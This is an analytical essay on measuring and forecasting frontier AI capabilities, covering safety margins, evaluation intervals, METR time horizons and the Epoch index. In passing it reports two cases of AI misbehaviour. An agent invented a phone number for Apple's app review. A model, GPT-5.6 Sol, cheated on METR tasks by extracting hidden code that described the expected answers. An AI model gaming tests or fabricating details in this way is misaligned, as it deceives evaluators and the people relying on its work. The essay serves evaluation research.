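Eli and Joel, researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly enhancements improve. They got only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how well enhancements combine, and tests on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities instead of measuring compute-equivalent gains on average tasks. Testing dangerous abilities directly seems better, because converting a score into compute and back adds the errors of the scaling curve to those of the test.

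### Choosing a safety margin

METR's example protocol for dangerous-capability tests suggests adding a safety margin, which is an allowance for an elicitation gap that nobody has measured. The margin is meant to cover enhancements that the developer might make before the next evaluation, and those that outsiders might make, particularly if they steal the model's weights.

METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 added 8 points, which gives some idea of how large such gains can be. But if the sampling errors before and after were independent, the true gain could have been between zero and about 16 points. A 16-point gain would take the hacking agent from 40% to 56%. METR describes such estimates as very approximate and the protocol as an early draft. The data also come from 2023 models on fairly easy tasks, so they are a weak basis for setting a margin today.

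Anthropic has tried several kinds of margin in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Davidson and colleagues, under the 2023 version a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached a threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. The 10% pass mark allows for an attacker who makes many attempts.

The early policy also included a "6x scaling buffer", so that evaluators would be warned well before further scaling made a model dangerous. An evaluator can convert this buffer from compute into a score. On the curve from the worked example, a model that scores 34% would reach 50% with six times the compute, so the buffer lowers a threshold of 50% to 34%. On the flatter benchmark, it lowers the threshold only to 46%. A scaffold that adds ten points would take a model from just under 46% to well over 50%. A buffer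 set as a fixed multiple of compute therefore gives the least protection against such gains on tests where scores rise slowly with compute.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk low in both cases, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

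By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the policy describes whom the model might help, such as people with an undergraduate science degree or a team with millions of dollars. These descriptions help an evaluator decide which conditions S* should cover.

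Dropping a number that Anthropic couldn't support is more honest than keeping it, but outsiders then have a harder time judging how far a model is from a capability threshold. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

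The European Commission asks for more explicit safety margins in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers that follow it have to quantify a margin before release that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025) promises state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins", which is a much weaker commitment unless the developer also states the number. A developer that quantifies its margin still has to base it on the same thin evidence about elicitation.

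### When to test again

A margin has to cover any gains in the score before the next test. If new tools and scaffolds raise the score on the hacking test by 1 point a month, the margin has to include 3 points for a result meant to hold for three months and 6 points for one meant to hold for six months.

In 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. More time for elicitation narrows the gap between a model's test score and what it can do with the best available elicitation, but a longer interval also gives outsiders more time to widen that gap. The change reduces the total gap only if Anthropic's better elicitation adds more points than outsiders can add in the extra three months.

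Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. If it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it analyses that model within 30 days. According to the law firm Kennedys, developers under the EU code run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life and, in most cases, review their whole framework at least once a year.

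Anthropic's two additional triggers both concern more capable models, but a new scaffold or a fall in the price of tokens can make an old model more dangerous between reports. An evaluator could watch for this by keeping a small set of targets that the agent almost opened and retrying them with each important new tool. The evaluator would also need to rerun the old setup, because an agent will sometimes open a target on a second attempt by luck. If the new setup does clearly better, the evaluator should repeat the full test.

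Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can accept a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can block a dangerous enhancement when one appears. Once the weights are public or stolen, it can no longer do this, so the margin has to cover every enhancement that anyone might add later.

### Results from old models and claims about "AI"

Academic papers often draw conclusions about much more than the system they tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a database of research published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Where possible, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested models with the best model publicly available at the time of the evaluation.

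The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available stated when the researchers ran their tests, so the audit estimated most of the dates. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, though the researchers behind those papers may also have chosen their models more carefully. It seems safe to conclude that most papers test models some way behind the best, but not that the typical distance is 10 points.

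An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested. If one model performs a task in a sound test, an evaluator can fairly write that AI can do it, but one model's failure doesn't justify writing that AI can't, especially if the model was old and the researchers made little effort to elicit the capability. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they don't know whether newer models would overturn any particular finding.

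Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how nine shortcomings, including a weaker model, no tools and a poor scaffold, could together leave about 12% of the best system's capability. They calculated this figure by multiplying the effects as though they were independent, which is also the weakness of multiplying compute-equivalent gains. They admit that four of the nine effects also include a change of model.

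One proposal to improve reporting is that journals and funders require a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. The checklist would let readers see which setup had failed, though it can't improve a weak test.

### Open-world evaluations

Benchmarks need many tasks because they measure average performance. Kapoor and colleagues recommend *open-world evaluations* for finding out the most an agent can do. In these, researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and study its work closely. The agent usually works in a live setting, with real websites or customers, and a person may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

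Such tests can reveal abilities that would be too expensive to measure hundreds of times. In one test, which cost about $20,000, Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) that could compile the Linux kernel. Close reading also catches behaviour that a pass-or-fail score misses. In Kapoor and colleagues' test, the agent that published an iPhone app invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A script that checked only whether the app was in the App Store would have recorded a success.

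Success in an open-world test is good evidence that a task is possible for an agent, but failure is harder to interpret. If evaluators help the agent past incidental obstacles, a failure is better evidence of a real limitation than a failed benchmark run would be, because some other explanations have been ruled out. But researchers may be able to afford only one run, and an agent that succeeds half the time could easily fail it. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend using these tests to rank models. Repeating a test a year later isn't a fair comparison either, because instructions for the task may be online by then.

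They advise researchers to define the ability they are measuring, test the setup beforehand and watch the agent while it works. Afterwards, researchers should document every human intervention, publish the agent's logs and report the cost. If they can afford repeated attempts, they should also report the success rate for a given budget, since a single best case doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

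### Reporting the score with its conditions

As an example of standardised testing, Costa cites an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI used controlled scaffolds, token budgets and non-public tasks, and reported these conditions alongside an overall capability estimate and the full cost. This makes its comparisons between models easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure the elicitation gap. To draw a conclusion about safety, an evaluator also has to report how much work went into elicitation and whether that work was still improving the score.

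A good report on the hacking test would name the model version, the scaffold and the date. It would state that the agent broke into 40% of the targets, give or take 7 points, with two million tokens and one attempt per target. It would also state that the team spent four weeks on elicitation and that fixing incidental failures raised the score to 45%. A reader could conclude that the agent can break into many targets of this kind. But if the safety threshold were 50%, the reader couldn't conclude that the model is safe to release, because sampling error alone could account for the gap between 45% and the threshold.

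## Extrapolating from today's results

Developers and governments also have to plan for models that don't exist yet. Most public forecasts of what those models will be able to do extend a trend in past results. Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into the leading models, so they plot results against release dates. The best-known plot of this kind shows METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

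A benchmark percentage has no obvious meaning outside the benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) therefore rates each task by how long it takes a person. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, it counts as a 4-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

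The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon.

METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of 8-hour tasks but would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

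A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so someone who knew the code might finish a "2-hour" task much sooner.

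### What goes into the trend

METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend:

h(T) = h₀ · 2^(T/d),

where T is the time since the starting date and d is the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, this fitted far better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because the ceiling would be as hard to estimate as it is in forecasts over training compute. An exponential avoids the problem by assuming that there is no ceiling within the range of the forecast.

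Release dates don't cause progress. Compared with the models of 2023, those of 2026 have more training compute, better algorithms, more post-training and better scaffolds. If the four effects multiply, their growth rates add up:

1/d = 1/d_compute + 1/d_algorithms + 1/d_post-training + 1/d_scaffolds.

Suppose four factors, including post-training, would each double the horizon every 16 months by itself, so that together they double it every 4 months. If post-training then stopped contributing, the doubling time would rise to 5.3 months, and a forecaster could not have predicted the change from the earlier data. This is plausible because developers have been spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing indefinitely.

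### From 12 hours to a working month

METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings (log₂(167/12)).

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
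| 4 months | Round figure in later accounts | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 25 months | Early 2028 |

The first and last figures come from the January 2026 revision of the method, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). They differ mainly because they cover different periods. The fit from 2019 includes the slower progress of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 years, while the fit from 2024 uses a short series, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. For models since 2023, METR's estimate is 131 days, or about four months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months but wrongly attributes the figure to METR's original plot, which showed about seven.

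The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but there is no rule for deciding which set of tasks gives the true doubling time.

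The starting point is at least as uncertain. METR first reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to aigazine. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, which probably explains most of the drop to 12 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, month-long tasks would be 19 months away if the true horizon were 6 hours, and 3 months away if it were 98 hours. That range is wider than the one in the table.

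The newsletter Understanding AI assumed that horizons would keep doubling every six or seven months, and so expected AI to complete month-long tasks in 2028. That is a reasonable use of the long-run trend, but a reader who sees only the date can't tell how much it depends on that assumption.

### Running out of long tasks

Forecasting a 167-hour horizon also means extrapolating far beyond what METR could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies past most of the data and depends on a few long tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

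The following month, it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
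| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can make the estimated horizon too short because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

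METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The trend is more precise than the measurement. Starting from 12 hours in February, the doubling times in the table would give a leading model a horizon of about 20 to 35 hours by late June. METR had used the trend in a similar way when it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk, "on-trend" improvement. Relying on the trend is sensible when the measurement is poor, but if evaluators use the trend to interpret an unclear result, they can't also count that result as evidence for the trend.

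In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

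### What survives a change of method

Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to measure the effect of errors in the human completion times. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even if few people attempted the task or some of them failed. Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%.

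If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. The doubling time changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than typical professionals. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

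*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks and reports a similar doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. But it puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. The evidence that horizons double every four or five months is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular model can do 12-hour tasks. A forecast of when models will manage month-long tasks requires both the doubling time and a current model's horizon.

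### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, has a steadier trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

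The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

The index is less likely than METR's suite to run out of hard tasks, because Epoch can add new benchmarks as models master the old ones. But the overall trend can be months ahead of or behind progress in a single subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 6-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress on the overall trend. Claude Fable 5.1, which was two points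 behind Astra overall, led it by three in software engineering.

Even a steady trend can change. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving faster since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

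Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this because some of the evidence came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no lasting change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump followed by 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because only a faster rate would keep widening the gap from the old trend.

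The index can't show why the pace changed, either. METR, which had access to internal data, was confident that a faster increase in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the new rate will last only as long as spending keeps growing faster, but better models could speed up the research further if METR is right.

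### Whether agreement is independent evidence

METR's horizons, the WeirdML horizons and the Epoch index all suggest a doubling time of between four and five months, which looks like confirmation from three sources. How much it adds depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If m measures are equally precise and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, their average is as precise as

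m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measures. With three measures and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.15, so the second and third add very little.

The true correlation is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is high. The three measures cover many of the same models and rely mostly on tasks that a program can mark. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such tasks resemble the ones developers use for reinforcement learning, so training could raise all three measures faster than it improves ordinary work. The conversion from index points to time horizons comes from models that METR had already measured, so it is not independent. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate extends METR's relationship to newer models without testing them on long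 tasks.

Costa examined this kind of dependence in an audit of the public evidence up to 12 August 2026. He had set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the data couldn't support a forecast and documented why. Of the 71 quantitative results in his record, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the record was as concentrated as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources.

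That 73% probably overstates the concentration a little. METR's 52 results in the audit are the 50% and 80% horizons for 26 models, and both horizons for a model come from the same curve. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa's main point still holds, since all 26 horizons depend on the same tasks and the same rules for handling problems such as cheating.

Costa also checked what happens when a new version of a test replaces an old one. Across seven models measured on both of METR's suites, one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who joined the two sets of results without adjusting for this would see an apparent speedup in progress even if only the tasks had changed. For MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope depended on the mathematical scale: it was 0.98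 when he compared the log-odds of a correct answer and 1.98 when he compared the logarithms of the scores. He estimates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

The audit is a preprint by one researcher, who selected the 62 models himself, so its percentages describe only his sample. Its practical advice is sound. Besides reporting test conditions, forecasters should explain how they combined different versions of a test and say which results share a source. They should also commit to the forecast in advance and score it later with a rule that rewards honest probabilities.

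### Success on real research tasks

Results from work inside AI companies depend less on the benchmarks and are much less impressive. Naam estimates from the companies' figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to account for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Converting index scores into METR horizons gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

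The evidence for slower growth depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. If we place each group at its geometric midpoint and draw METR's kind of curve through the two points, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
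|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve became flatter, so the length of task they could complete reliably barely changed. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the data. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. Still, these figures suggest that reliability on real work has improved slowly, not that progress on real work is slow in general. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

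Some of the difference in level comes from how success is defined. METR found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, often because of poor quality. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate a job should use the stricter standard. The looser standard may be more accurate for forecasting attacks, because an attacker doesn't care whether the code is tidy.

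### How past forecasts turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and a commenter on tdo's post put it at 75% that August, so the gain was about half of what the scenario predicted.

The scenario's fast trend had the 80% time horizon reaching 4 hours at the end of 2025. Another commenter called GPT-5's new score of 25 minutes strong evidence against that trend. In Naam's version of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than predicted, though METR had since changed its tasks in a way that raised recent models' horizons. Someone scoring the scenario in August 2025 would therefore have judged it much more harshly than someone scoring it in spring 2026.

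In the scenario's fast path, agents also complete months-long tasks by late 2026. That can't be checked with METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are more than a hundred times lower.

Forecasters have also expected too little. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3. These are a few forecasts that people remembered because they were striking, so they can't establish whether forecasters are generally too optimistic or too cautious. A fair test would need many forecasts, all recorded in advance and scored.

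### What a trend can be used for

Supporters of aggregate trends can argue that forecasting a trend doesn't require understanding each of its causes, just as an insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without knowing what will kill each one. When many separate causes contribute, one may offset a slowdown in another. The time horizon kept growing as developers moved from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a forecaster who had waited for a theory of each would have missed most of the growth.

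This is a good argument for using trends in planning. METR's suite became unreliable above 16 hours. Adding tasks of up to 167 hours would extend its range by 3.4 doublings, or a little over a year if each doubling takes four months. Since long tasks are slow to build and expensive to time, evaluators should start on the next set well before the current one becomes unreliable, whatever is driving the trend.

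The argument is much weaker for a specific dangerous capability, because insurers rely on averages over many people, whereas a safety threshold concerns one ability. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Kapoor and colleagues report that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 10 to 100 times shorter than for text. Even within AI research at OpenAI, agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time and at writing code for running models 25% of the time. Horizons also depend on test conditions. The larger token limit in AISI's hacking tests lengthened the best models' estimated horizons about sevenfold, which is equivalent to 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

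Suppose a government assumes that models will cross the 50% threshold on the invented hacking test when their general time horizon reaches 40 hours. If that horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, they will cross it in September 2026. But if models can handle tasks ten times longer in hacking than in general software work, they crossed the threshold in August 2025. If they can handle tasks only a tenth as long, they won't cross it until October 2027. Running the hacking test on a current model would narrow that range far more than a better estimate of the doubling time.
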